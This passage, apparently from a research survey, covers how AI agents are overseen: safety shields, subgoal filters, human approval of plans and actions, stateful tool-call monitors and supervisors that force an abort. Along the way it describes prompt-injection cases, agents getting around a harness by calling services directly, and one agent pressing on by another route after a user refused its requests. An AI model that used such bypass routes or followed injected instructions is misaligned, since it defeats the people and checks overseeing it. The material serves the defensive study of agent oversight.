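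It also excludes everything that happens after the option ends, so an option that leaves a car just short of an unavoidable collision can have a safety of 1.

### Looking further ahead or deciding at a higher level

Ascari and colleagues tested the method in LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid. The agent has to reach a goal, and in about half of the episodes it is school time and pedestrians occupy the shortest route. Each of its four options moves it to the next intersection in one direction. On the "stochastic map", there is a 30% chance at each step that the agent repeats its previous move instead of making the one it chose, so it may fail to stop in front of a pedestrian.

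On this map, option shielding led to 98% fewer violations than one-step action shielding when the critic was pretrained, and 75% fewer when it learned during the run. Both methods learned to reach the goal almost optimally. The 75% figure is the fairer comparison, because the pretrained critic had already learned from transitions collected in a separate phase.

On the large map, the agent with one-step shielding had few violations but never learned to reach the goal, so its violation count can't be fairly compared with the others. Among the agents that did learn to reach the goal, the one using option shielding with a critic that learned during the run had 87% fewer violations than the agent with unshielded options, and 83% fewer than the agent whose options were trained with an adjustable penalty for violations.

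The stochastic map is a difficult test for a one-step shield. The shield's safety program checks whether the next cell is occupied but doesn't account for inertia, so it allows the agent to move next to a pedestrian, where an attempt to stop may fail. The option critic can account for inertia because it learns from observed outcomes.

The two shields therefore differ in both the level at which they intervene and how far ahead they evaluate. If every option lasts one step, the option shield becomes the action shield, so level and foresight change together. To separate their effects, an experiment would need an action shield whose critic evaluates as far ahead as the option shield's, or an option shield that evaluates only the first step.

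Foresight probably explains most of the improvement. The one-step shield fails because it cannot predict the consequences of inertia, and an action shield that could predict them would avoid the same situations. It could also revise its decision at every step, while the option shield cannot intervene again until the option ends.

Working with options does make foresight easier, because the safety of an option doesn't depend on how the upper level chooses among options. The critic can therefore learn from data collected under any upper-level policy, and its estimates stay valid as that policy changes. A farsighted action critic would have to predict the agent's later choices, which keep changing during training.

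### Training the upper level to propose safe subgoals

Filtering limits the agent to subgoals it already has. Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026), in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, trained an upper-level policy to generate new, safe ones. Every few steps, this policy proposes a nearby state as the next subgoal, and a lower-level policy tries to reach it.

They first trained a model to estimate whether a proposed state was safe, and rewarded the upper level for choosing states that scored well. But the policy sometimes chose safe subgoals that the lower level could not reach, for example because they lay behind an obstacle. This happened even though training also encouraged subgoals within a fixed number of steps. In such cases, the upper level's plan includes a route that the lower level cannot take, which is the kind of mismatch that the observer property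 rules out.

Gorbov and colleagues therefore added a second critic, Q, which predicts the total cost from now until the end of the episode if the agent pursues the subgoal. The cost counts steps in unsafe states, and d is the limit for an episode. A weight λ determines how strongly the predicted cost counts against a subgoal, and training updates it by

λ ← max(0, λ + Q − d).

The weight grows while the predicted cost exceeds the limit. This critic learns from the costs of actual attempts, so it can reject a subgoal that looks safe but leads the agent through danger. It does not measure reachability directly, and an attempt that harmlessly fails to reach the subgoal would add no cost.

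The route to a safe and reachable subgoal can still be dangerous. To deal with this, the lower level uses a learned model of the world to predict where its actions will lead. During training, the system predicts the state after a random number of steps and penalises the lower level if that state looks unsafe. Checking every predicted state worked worse, because training became unstable and prediction errors accumulated.

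Gorbov and colleagues tested a simulated four-legged robot in a C-shaped maze, comparing the full system with versions that trained only one level for safety. Training only the upper level substantially reduced the safety cost, but the robot could still enter danger zones on its way to a safe subgoal. Training the lower level as well reduced the cost further and made it less variable.

The full system reached the goal in 88% of episodes in this maze, with an average cost of 15.2 against a limit of 25. Several methods without a hierarchy also stayed under the limit but never reached the goal, mainly because the robot stood still. Similarly, an overseer can prevent bad releases by never letting the agent begin.

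In a harder W-shaped maze, the limit was an average of 200 steps too close to a wall per episode, and episodes lasted at most 500 steps. The full system succeeded in 35% of episodes and averaged 183 such steps, so it counted as safe. A limit on an average is much weaker than a specification that every run must obey. The method also has no overseer after training that could refuse a bad subgoal.

An earlier method by some of the same researchers leaves even less for an overseer to check. *Safe Policy Exploration Improvement via Subgoals* (Angulo, Gorbov and colleagues, 2024) uses subgoals only to guide training. Once trained, the robot runs a single policy and proposes no subgoals for an overseer to reject.

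### People approving plans

Language-model agents write their plans in words, so people can read them. *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system for working with agents, shows the user an editable list of steps before the agent acts. One purpose is to let the user watch the execution less closely. The study design in *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) ties the plan more directly to actions, because the agent turns each main step into a single action. A step that could mean two actions counts as a flaw in the plan.

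Approving a plan takes less effort than approving every action, which leads people to stop paying attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity and Anthropic identify this "approval fatigue" as a core vulnerability, and it lists reviewing plans before execution among the alternatives. It also warns of attacks that show reviewers harmless-looking summaries, and a plan written by a compromised agent could be one.

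Approval rates are weak evidence of how well people review plans. *Waypoint* (2026) cites the deployment of HULA, a coding system, in which engineers approved 82% of the successfully generated plans. This figure doesn't show how many of the plans deserved approval or how carefully the engineers read them. *Waypoint* also points out that reviewers can't tell from a list of steps which ones depend on guesses about the code.

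For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that many put considerable effort into planning with their agents. Some then treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done and reviewed it instead of the code. Most of the developers rarely watched the agent work, and one said of the intermediate steps, "I don't care what it does". Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company and most gave their agents small tasks, so reviewing the plan instead of the code may be more or less common elsewhere. But it is risky, because the agents tested by Oota and colleagues often departed from their plans.

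Reviewers may overestimate how much a better display helps them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies in which people checked records of an agent's work. With a standard display, they missed small errors that had large effects. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not make their final judgments meaningfully more accurate.

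Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied whether people make better decisions in advance or when the agent is about to act. The study used standing rules, which, like plan approvals, people set before the agent starts. 113 people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling.

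People who reviewed actions one at a time blocked about 60% of these seven actions. A second group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, including spending money and deleting things. Its blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower.

The main reason was that participants with standing rules seldom committed themselves in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they usually said yes. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, 133 had a person's approval. The "never" rules, by contrast, blocked every action they covered. The comparison is weaker because Yan recruited some extra participants only for the group with standing rules instead of assigning everyone at random.

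In an experiment with 48 participants, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming steps during a task reduced completion time by 13.54%, and that 81% of participants preferred this to confirming only at the end. A person who approves a plan at the start could also confirm later steps, especially those the agent cannot undo.

A program like Soteria's strict mode could make the developers' assumption true by holding the agent to the plan they approved, but they would still have to notice if the plan was bad.

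## Constraining primitive actions during execution

An overseer of primitive actions reviews each tool call or motor command before it runs, so it can use everything that has happened so far, including events that a person approving the plan in advance couldn't have known about. If it sees the full history of the environment, it can enforce any safety rule about the environment that an overseer of subgoals can. Many action filters can't do this because they ignore what came before the current call or what could come after it.

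### Shields that look ahead

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, used a shield to keep a reinforcement learning agent safe during and after learning. A program computes the shield in advance from a safety rule and a coarse model of the environment. The model can leave out rewards and probabilities but must include everything the real environment might do.

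One example is a shield for a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. While the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out whether the valve is open or closed. The tank must never run dry or fill up, and the agent must wait at least three seconds between opening and closing the valve. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. At 94 litres, nothing would go wrong in the next second, but three seconds at 2 litres per second with no outflow would fill the tank. A filter that checked only the next second would let the agent open the valve, and the agent might then have to either let the tank fill or close the valve too soon.

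The program finds such limits by treating the problem as a game in which the environment picks the next observation, the agent picks an action, and the agent loses if the rule is ever broken. The program removes every state from which the environment can force a loss. The shield then permits an action only if it leads to one of the remaining states. This resembles the backward computation of a supervisor, except that it requires the agent to always have a safe action left, rather than a way to finish its task.

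A shield can therefore account for consequences any number of steps ahead, even though it constrains one action at a time. The one-step shield that Ascari and colleagues tested failed near pedestrians because its rules left out the agent's inertia. A shield computed from a model that includes inertia would keep the agent further from pedestrians. The distance might be excessive, because a model without probabilities has to allow for the agent slipping at every step.

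Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to attach a shield. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of the safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield replaces the agent's chosen action if it is unsafe, which takes more power than a supervisor has in the basic theory. A post-posed shield also works on an agent that has finished training and has no information about the shield. The shield has to stay in place, because training can penalise the agent for unsafe choices but doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids them.

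The shield interferes as little as possible, forbidding an action only if it could lead to an unavoidable violation in some environment that fits the model. Its guarantee no longer holds if the real environment does something that the model rules out.

### Why a filter needs a memory

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of harm that isn't visible in any single call. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A vendor's note contains hidden instructions, which the agent follows by copying the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. This request is forbidden only because of how the agent made the file, since the agent is allowed to use the email tool, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file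 name looks ordinary.

A filter that judges each call alone has to treat "send report.csv" the same way whether the file contains totals or raw rows. In the release example, it has to treat "publish" the same way before and after an incident. Even if the incident is in its log, the filter can prevent bad releases only by blocking all releases, just like an overseer that cannot see incidents.

Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records where each file came from. When the agent writes a new file, the monitor treats it as possibly containing anything the agent read to make it. The monitor compares a proposed call with the user's original restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record has a gap, "unknown".

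They tested it on 80 scripted situations in which the violation depended on earlier steps:

| Version of the monitor | Violations detected |
|---|---|
| Full monitor | 86.2% |
| Without the links between files | 60.0% |
| Without the user's restriction | 37.5% |
| Without any accumulated state | 20.0% |

The monitor, used as a gate that blocked both violations and unknowns, reduced the number of attacked runs with a harmful effect from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for another. With the gate, each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. Both agents used small models (about 8 billion parameters), so the number of attacks that succeeded without the gate is weak evidence about current frontier models. The detection figures depend less on the agent because the situations were scripted.

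### An execution harness built on a Petri net

Gu and Zhu's *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* combines memory with look-ahead. The harness sits between a language model and its tools and determines whether an action may happen now, based on what has already happened and what the agent has used up.

It stores this information in a Petri net, which has places that hold marks and transitions that stand for actions and events. A mark can stand for an approval, a test result or one unit of budget. A transition can fire only if the places that feed it hold enough marks. When it fires, it removes those marks and puts new ones elsewhere. The distribution of marks over the places, called the marking, serves as the state.

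When the model proposes a tool call, the harness executes it only if it passes four checks:

1. The interface can match the proposal to a controllable transition of the net.
2. A validator accepts the content of the call, for example because the recipient is on an approved list.
3. The net holds the marks that the transition needs.
4. The supervisor permits the transition at the current marking.

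If any check fails, the model gets an error message and may propose another action. The third check blocks an injected "deploy immediately" instruction, however persuasive, because deploying uses up a mark that only an approval can create.

The designer decides whether an action spends a condition or only tests it. Suppose the place "approved" starts empty, each human approval adds one mark to it, and each deployment removes one. Then, at any time,

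marks in "approved" = approvals so far − deployments so far ≥ 0.

The number of deployments can therefore never exceed the number of approvals. An "approved" flag is weaker, since an attacker who gets the agent to deploy twice can use the same flag both times. The Petri net enforces this limit with a single place for any number of approvals. A finite automaton would need a separate state for each possible number of unused approvals, so the designer would have to set a maximum in advance.

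A mark can also carry data. For example, if each approval includes a digital fingerprint of the files the reviewer saw, the agent cannot use that approval for different files.

The harness treats incoming messages and incidents as uncontrollable transitions, just as it treats tool results and human decisions, and updates the net when it detects them. If an event arrives that the net doesn't allow at the current marking, the harness stops admitting calls and alerts a person, because the net may no longer describe the real system.

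The same backward computation used for the release plant produces the supervisor, with markings in place of states. The supervisor permits a controllable transition only if that transition leads to a marking the computation has not deleted. The computation is done before the agent runs, so during the run the supervisor only looks up answers in a table. This table can be very large, because the number of markings can grow exponentially with the size of the net.

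Gu and Zhu compared the harness with a classifier that blocks malicious instructions but misses 10% or 30% of them. They used a script in place of the language model. Even with no injected instructions, about 15% of runs with the classifier ended in an unauthorized deployment, because the script sometimes proposed deploying too early by mistake and the classifier checked only for malice. No run with the harness ended in an unauthorized deployment, but the harness refused about 1.5 harmless proposals per run. After a refusal, the script went on to the next step, which a real model might not do.

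### When the guarantee carries over to the real system

The supervisor's guarantee applies to the net. Gu and Zhu prove that it also holds for the running system under four assumptions, the last of which has two parts. The table gives their example of a failure for each.

| Assumption | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Initial correspondence | The net's first marking describes the real starting state | The net starts with an approval that nobody gave |
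| Step simulation | Each executed call or reported event changes the net and the system in matching ways | The interface treats a call that deletes the production database as one that deletes the staging database |
| Safety reflection | Every unsafe state of the system corresponds to a forbidden marking | The designer forgets to forbid the markings in which a credential has leaked |
| Complete mediation of actions | Every consequential action goes through the harness | The agent calls the deployment service directly from a shell |
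| Complete mediation of events | The harness learns of every external event that matters | An incident freezes releases, but nobody tells the harness |

The first and third assumptions depend on how carefully the designer writes the net. The second depends mostly on the interface, which Gu and Zhu consider the most error-prone part in practice. The harness must also process one event at a time, so that nothing changes between checking a call and executing it.

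To stop the agent from bypassing the harness, the designer can run the agent in a sandbox and keep its tool credentials with a trusted broker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring.

A sandbox doesn't help with external events. The harness receives the result of every call it executes, and it can require people to submit approvals through its own interface. But it can account for an incident only if the source reports it before the harness admits the next call. In the release example, the harness could query the security scanner for its latest findings each time the agent proposes to publish. If nobody reports an incident, the harness is like an overseer that cannot see incidents, except that it has no indication that information is missing, so it permits the release.

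Even if all the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only which actions happen, in what order and how often. A permitted upload may contain a backdoor, and a permitted email may contain a stolen password. The validator may catch such content, but Gu and Zhu do not analyse how well it works. The net can require a new approval for every deployment, but a reviewer may still approve a malicious file, perhaps without reading it.

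### The cost of refusing late

Each time a language model retries after a refusal, it uses another inference call. Gu and Zhu show that a maximally permissive supervisor can therefore require far more inference calls than a stricter one.

In their example, an agent at the start proposes to enter a room with probability a and to go directly to its goal with probability 1 − a. In the room, it proposes to cause a fault, which is forbidden, with probability b and to leave for the goal with probability 1 − b. After a refusal, it draws again from the same probabilities. Each proposal costs 1.

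The maximally permissive supervisor lets the agent enter the room, because the room itself is safe, and refuses only the fault. The first call always succeeds. With probability a, it takes the agent into the room, where the agent needs 1/(1 − b) calls on average before it proposes to leave. The expected cost is

1 + a/(1 − b).

A stricter supervisor refuses to let the agent enter. The agent then needs 1/(1 − a) calls on average before it proposes the direct route, so the expected cost is

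1/(1 − a) = 1 + a/(1 − a).

Both supervisors are safe and leave the agent a way to finish. The two formulas differ only in the last denominator, so the permissive supervisor has a higher cost exactly when b is greater than a.

Suppose a = 0.2 and b = 0.9. The permissive supervisor requires 1 + 0.2/0.1 = 3 calls on average, and the stricter one requires 1/0.8 = 1.25. After a refusal at the door, the agent's next proposal is acceptable with probability 0.8, compared with only 0.1 in the room. As b approaches 1, the permissive supervisor's average grows without limit, while the stricter one's stays at 1.25.

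If each run has a fixed budget of calls, the difference affects how often the agent fails its task. With ten calls, the agent fails under the permissive supervisor if it enters the room and then proposes the fault nine times in a row, which happens in 0.2 · 0.9⁹ ≈ 7.7% of runs. Under the stricter supervisor, it fails only if it proposes to enter ten times in a row, which happens in about one in ten million runs.

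Real products have such limits. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding agent in which a classifier checks each tool call. After three blocked calls in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking its user for approval. An agent in the room with b = 0.9 would reach the limit of three in a row 73% of the time.

A supervisor should refuse a safe action if the expected loss from continuing after it is higher than the expected loss from refusing it and letting the agent try again. Gu and Zhu apply this rule to a release agent that must run tests and a security scan, in either order, before it deploys. Suppose an injected instruction makes the agent ask to deploy too early, but only when it has run the tests and not the scan. If the probability of that request is above 43/60, about 72%, the supervisor with the lowest expected loss blocks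 the tests until the scan has run, so the agent never reaches the point where it keeps asking to deploy. At a probability of 90%, this reduces the average number of extra refusals per run from 4.4 to 1.2.

Refusing early means stopping the agent while it still has good alternatives that it is likely to choose. The agent often has such alternatives at the start of a subgoal, when it can still pick another. If the room stands for a risky subgoal, the stricter supervisor does what an overseer of subgoals would do. But an overseer of primitive actions can have the same effect by refusing the subgoal's first action, and it can still refuse the fault if the agent enters the room anyway.

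The calculation needs estimates of a and b. Bad estimates can't make the supervisor unsafe, because it still refuses everything the maximally permissive supervisor refuses, but they can increase the number of calls it takes. If the true values are a = 0.99 and b = 0.01 but the designer estimates 0.5 and 0.99, the result is the stricter supervisor, which takes 100 calls on average, while the permissive one takes 2. The calculation also assumes that the agent draws from the same probabilities after each refusal. This is doubtful for a language model, which reads the error message and may change its approach or give up.

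A preemptive shield avoids most retries by giving the agent a list of permitted actions. Gu and Zhu instead assume that the harness hides this list, partly because an attacker who controls the agent could learn from it. Refusals reveal the same information, but only for one proposed action at a time.

### How other tool-call monitors compare

Most monitors from 2025 and 2026 enforce rules that someone has written, without computing what could happen later. They differ in how much of the execution history their rules can use.

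*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes AgentSpec as checking each action against a developer's rules and Progent as limiting the agent's tool privileges for each task. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) observe that typical rules of this kind check only the pending call and at most a flag set earlier in the session. An engine that keeps state can check more history, but the developer has to write the code for this again for each application.

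In *Sapien* (2026), the policy describes whole sequences of tool calls in a form similar to regular expressions. The monitor permits a call only if adding it to the calls so far forms the beginning of a permitted sequence. Rules can compare values across steps, and a language model judges conditions that are hard to formalise.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) goes further and checks the rules while the model is still writing the call. Its system, Agent-C, keeps a record of all calls, results and relevant tool data. A rule might let the agent look up an order only if it has already identified the customer and the order belongs to that customer. If the call being written would break a rule, Agent-C goes back and has the model generate a different one, up to a retry limit.

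| Monitor | What it uses to decide | Does it plan for events it can't refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | a developer's rules about the current action, with limited history | no |
| Progent | tool privileges for the task, which can change during a run | no |
| Agent-C | the full record of calls and results, plus tool data | no |
| *Sapien* | the full sequence of calls and their values | it checks only that some permitted continuation exists |
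| ProbGuard | a learned model that predicts violations | yes, by estimating probabilities |
| Gu and Zhu's harness | the marking of a Petri net | yes, for every possible event |

The last column matters even for a monitor with a perfect memory. In the release plant without "abort", "start, upload" is the beginning of a clean release, so a monitor that only checks for a permitted continuation allows the upload. If an incident then occurs, the agent is stuck. A monitor without look-ahead can match a synthesized supervisor if its rule is already controllable and leaves a way to finish, but the person who writes the rule has to ensure this.

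Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on customer service tasks in retail and air travel. Agents with open-weight models followed the rules 38% of the time on average without guardrails, 74% with DynaGuard, which uses another language model to judge the agent's output, 82% with AgentSpec, and 100% with Agent-C. The 100% follows from the design, since Agent-C blocks every call that breaks a formal rule. Agents also completed more tasks correctly with Agent-C, which is more informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 71.8% to 75.2%, and GPT-5 from 66.1% to 70.6%. These gains suggest that refusing a call need not reduce task completion much if the refusal leads the model straight to a permitted call.

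Rules that depend on earlier events are reliable only if the record includes those events. Kekatos and colleagues ran five general rules, such as "no deletion without prior approval", over recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks, but also 29.3% of the harmless runs. The recordings contain no approvals, so the deletion rule flagged every deletion. On banking tasks, where legitimate work also involves moving money, the rules flagged 97.4% of the successful attacks and 79.2% of the harmless runs.

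Timing also matters if the monitor is meant to prevent harm. A rule fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of the successful attacks, at that call in another 17.7%, and not at all in the rest.

Attackers can also write to the record. Once an attacker had planted a single line in what the agent read, a simple check of where a payee's details came from missed 94% to 99% of the cases it would otherwise have caught. Kekatos and colleagues closed this gap by accepting the details only from the lookup that should have produced them. In terms of the earlier theory, an overseer sees an event reliably only if neither the agent nor the attacker can fake it.

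### People approving single actions

In many products, the agent pauses before a risky call so that the user, rather than the harness, can allow or deny it. The evidence that people do this well is weak.

In an experiment by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers did coding work with an agent, and one permission prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, while Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its classifier is better. Still, the decline within sessions fits the usual account of approval fatigue.

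Anthropic also reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it shows them. People may read plans more carefully, or plans may contain more to disagree with, such as a choice of method that has nothing to do with safety.

People do better in shorter studies. In Yan's experiment, the group that reviewed every action blocked about 60% of the unrequested ones, which took 18 prompts and 142 seconds of attention per session. In another group, a model reviewed the actions first. This reduced the prompts to 10, and the model still passed all seven unrequested actions on to the participants. But the participants approved 46% of those seven, so this group blocked no more than the first. Some approvals were understandable. More than 80% of participants in both groups let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which looked helpful although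 nobody had asked for it.

A typical prompt also hides what the person would need to know, because it shows only the next step. Hossain and colleagues gave four groups of 20 people different versions of the prompt for the same set of requests, half of them unsafe:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
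| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from simply showing people the history. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either version. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, and half of the requests in the study were unsafe. Real users see dangerous requests much more rarely and have less reason to stay alert.

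Many users respond to the burden by switching off the check. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. A human overseer here faces the same problem as any overseer checking a tool call that runs a whole script.

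Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes one who refused several requests, then saw the agent continue by another approach and couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit they had tried to set. A supervisor that works from a specification would apply the same rule to the new approach, whereas a person has to recognise that the new request leads to the same result.

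Automatic checks could leave people with fewer but harder decisions. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the gate block clear violations and ask a person only when the monitor returns "unknown", with the missing evidence stated in the prompt. They did not test this. When they removed part of the monitor's log and blocked every unknown case, agents completed only 76.7% of harmless tasks, so a person might still have to answer many questions if the log is incomplete.

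## Constraining when a subgoal ends

An overseer that refuses "publish" after an incident keeps the release safe, but the agent may then never abort, and the files stay on the staging server. Something still has to bring the subgoal to an end. An overseer placed at termination can have four different powers, and products tend to call all of them "stopping":

- refusing to let a subgoal count as finished;
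- setting a limit on time, steps or money;
- offering the agent an abort;
- forcing an abort.

In the first two, the supervisor blocks an event, and the third only adds an event to the plant, so all three fit ordinary supervisory control. But to force an abort, the supervisor has to make an event happen, which the basic theory does not allow.

### What refusals and limits can do

In the release plant, the release completes on its own, so nobody can reject its completion. Many subgoals of language-model agents instead end with a message from the model that the work is complete, which the surrounding software can reject. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes coding agents that saw that much of a partly built project worked and declared the job done. Anthropic's remedy was a file that listed every required feature, all initially marked as failing. The agent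 updates this file itself, so the file can remind it of unfinished work but can't prevent it from stopping. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also lets users run a script whenever the agent tries to stop, and the script can send it back to work.

If such a script requires tests that can never pass, the agent can't finish the subgoal or leave it. To avoid this, Claude Code passes the script a record of whether the script has already sent the agent back, so it can let the agent stop. Refusing completion also doesn't prevent harm within the subgoal, because the agent keeps acting.

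A limit prevents further actions once the agent has used up its allowance. In *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, the budget is a stock of marks that tool calls use up. Gu and Zhu note that this budget doesn't make the system nonblocking, because the marks can run out before the agent reaches a finished state.

Suppose the release agent has three calls. It can retry a failed upload and can abort at any point before publishing, but aborting also uses a call. If it uses all three calls on uploads, it can neither publish nor abort. The backward computation detects this dead end and blocks the third upload so that one call remains, whereas a simple counter would allow that upload.

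Step limits also provide the bound on an option's duration that Ascari and colleagues need to compute its safety values. A limit of N steps guarantees that an overseer attached to the upper level can make a decision at least every N steps. But the limit ends the subgoal wherever the agent is, without any cleanup.

Offering the agent an abort worked well in the release plant when the overseer could also refuse "publish". The offer alone guarantees very little, because an agent that can abort after an incident can also ignore the offer.

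### Forcing an event

Reniers and Cai treat forcing an event and refusing it as separate powers, so an overseer may have one, both or neither. A pedestrian can force a crossing by hurrying in front of a slow car, and can also decide not to cross. An air traffic controller can make a plane land within fifteen minutes but cannot keep it in the air forever.

After each history, their supervisor chooses between two modes. It can refuse some controllable events, as before. Or it can name one or more forcible events, and then one of these happens before anything else, including events that nobody can refuse. A specification K is forcibly controllable if, after every history w in K̄, at least one of these conditions holds:

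- every uncontrollable event that the plant can generate after w leads to another history in K̄;
- some forcible event after w leads to a history in K̄, and no unforcible event does.

The first condition is ordinary controllability. The second needs its last clause because forcing pre-empts harmless events along with harmful ones, so a rule that relies on forcing at w cannot also leave other events possible there. Reniers and Cai proved that a nonblocking supervisor for K exists exactly when K is forcibly controllable. If K is not, it still has a largest forcibly controllable part, which a program can compute.

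In the release plant, an overseer of terminations that could only refuse "abort" was the weakest of all, because it could not guarantee safety. An overseer that can force "abort" does guarantee it, by waiting until an incident occurs and then forcing the abort before the agent can publish. After "start, upload, incident", only "abort" leads to an allowed history, so the second condition holds. After every other allowed history, nothing that can happen next in the plant breaks the rule, so the first condition holds. All seven allowed histories survive, as they do with an overseer that can refuse "publish". The forcing overseer also guarantees that the agent leaves the staging server after an incident, whereas a refusing overseer only guarantees that the agent can leave.

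The power to force an abort complicates the computation. It may keep a state only because an abort can be forced there, and later find that the abort leads to a dead end. It must then delete that state, so Reniers and Cai's algorithm keeps a list of the states that depend on forcing.

The other complication is that rules can conflict when there are several overseers. Two rules that only concern safety can never conflict if overseers enforce them by refusal, but they can if overseers enforce them by forcing events. Suppose one rule requires every incident to end in an abort and another requires a handover to a person. An overseer can enforce either rule alone by forcing the required event. Together, the rules forbid both events, so the overseers have nothing left to force and cannot pre-empt whatever the agent does next.

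### What forcing has to outrun

Theories that include a clock represent the passing of time as an event called "tick", which no overseer can refuse. But an overseer can make a forcible event happen before the next tick. An overseer that can only refuse events cannot enforce the rule "cancel the release within ten minutes of an incident", but one that can also force events can, by forcing the cancellation before the tick that ends the ten minutes.

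Earlier work on systems with clocks, which Reniers and Cai review, distinguishes weak forcing, which pre-empts only the clock, from strong forcing, which pre-empts every other event. With weak forcing, the abort occurs before the deadline, but the agent may still publish before the abort. Only strong forcing, which Reniers and Cai adopt for their own theory, makes the release safe without a refusal.

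A harness that sits between a model and its tools can force an abort by running it directly and holding back the agent's other calls in the meantime. This pre-empts anything the agent has yet to do, but not a call it has already sent or a deployment service that is finishing by itself. *Modular Control of Discrete Event System for Modeling and Mitigating Power System* (2025) applies forcing to power grids, where an overloaded line may trip and start a cascade of failures. The supervisor cannot block the trip, so it forces load shedding, which cuts off some demand before the line trips. The paper states that this assumes load shedding happens first. Forcing an agent to abort relies on a similar assumption, so somebody has to check that the abort happens in time.

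Suppose the order to abort takes effect only after one more event. The agent uploads the files, an incident occurs, and the overseer orders the abort, but the agent publishes before the order takes effect. The run is now in state 6, where the files are public and "abort" is no longer possible. A delay of one event is therefore enough for the overseer to lose the whole guarantee.

Control theorists have studied this kind of failure in networks. *Networked Supervisory Control Synthesis of Timed Discrete-Event Systems* (2021) traces the work back to Balemi, who required that an uncontrollable event never invalidate a command on its way to the plant. It explains that designers can ignore the delay and use ordinary methods if a system meets this condition. The release plant does not meet the condition under an overseer of terminations, because this overseer cannot refuse "publish", which invalidates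 "abort".

The same paper objects to counting delays in events, since one event may take much longer than another. *Distributed Nonblocking Supervisory Control of Timed Discrete-Event Systems with Communication Delays* (2023) counts clock ticks instead and builds the communication channel, including lost messages, into the model of the plant. In clock time, a forced abort is safe only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to halt < shortest time from incident to publication.

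If a report of the incident reaches the harness in time for it to refuse "publish", the abort can arrive seconds or hours later without causing harm.

### When the overseer cannot see the incident

Forcing also depends on what the overseer sees. Tong and Cai worked out the condition for a supervisor that can force events, cannot refuse any, and misses some of what happens. They call it forcing consistency. For every visible record, there must be one set F of forcible events that suits all histories in K̄ with that record:

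- if the plant can generate some event in F after the history, then the events that stay within K̄ are exactly the events in F that are possible there;
- if it can generate none of them, then every possible event stays within K̄.

Such a supervisor exists for K if and only if K is forcing consistent.

In the release plant, the seven allowed histories are still forcing consistent even when the overseer cannot observe the incident. After "start, upload", the overseer always orders an abort. In this plant, "abort" is possible only if an incident has occurred, so otherwise the order has no effect and the agent publishes. The overseer doesn't need a sensor for the incident because the abort mechanism already responds differently depending on whether one has occurred.

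A sensible designer would also let the agent abort a clean upload, but then the same order would cancel clean and dirty releases alike. The overseer would have to give up either the clean releases or the ability to cancel dirty ones. A standing order is still useful because it removes the delay between overseer and agent, but it requires something at the deployment end to detect the incident.

Tong and Cai's theory leaves out refusals, so nobody can yet use it to work out what an overseer can guarantee when it can also refuse but observes imperfectly. Most agent products have this kind of overseer.

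### Thirty-five seconds

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs, including agents in training or testing, and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), this limit is among the safeguards in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. Jobs also stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

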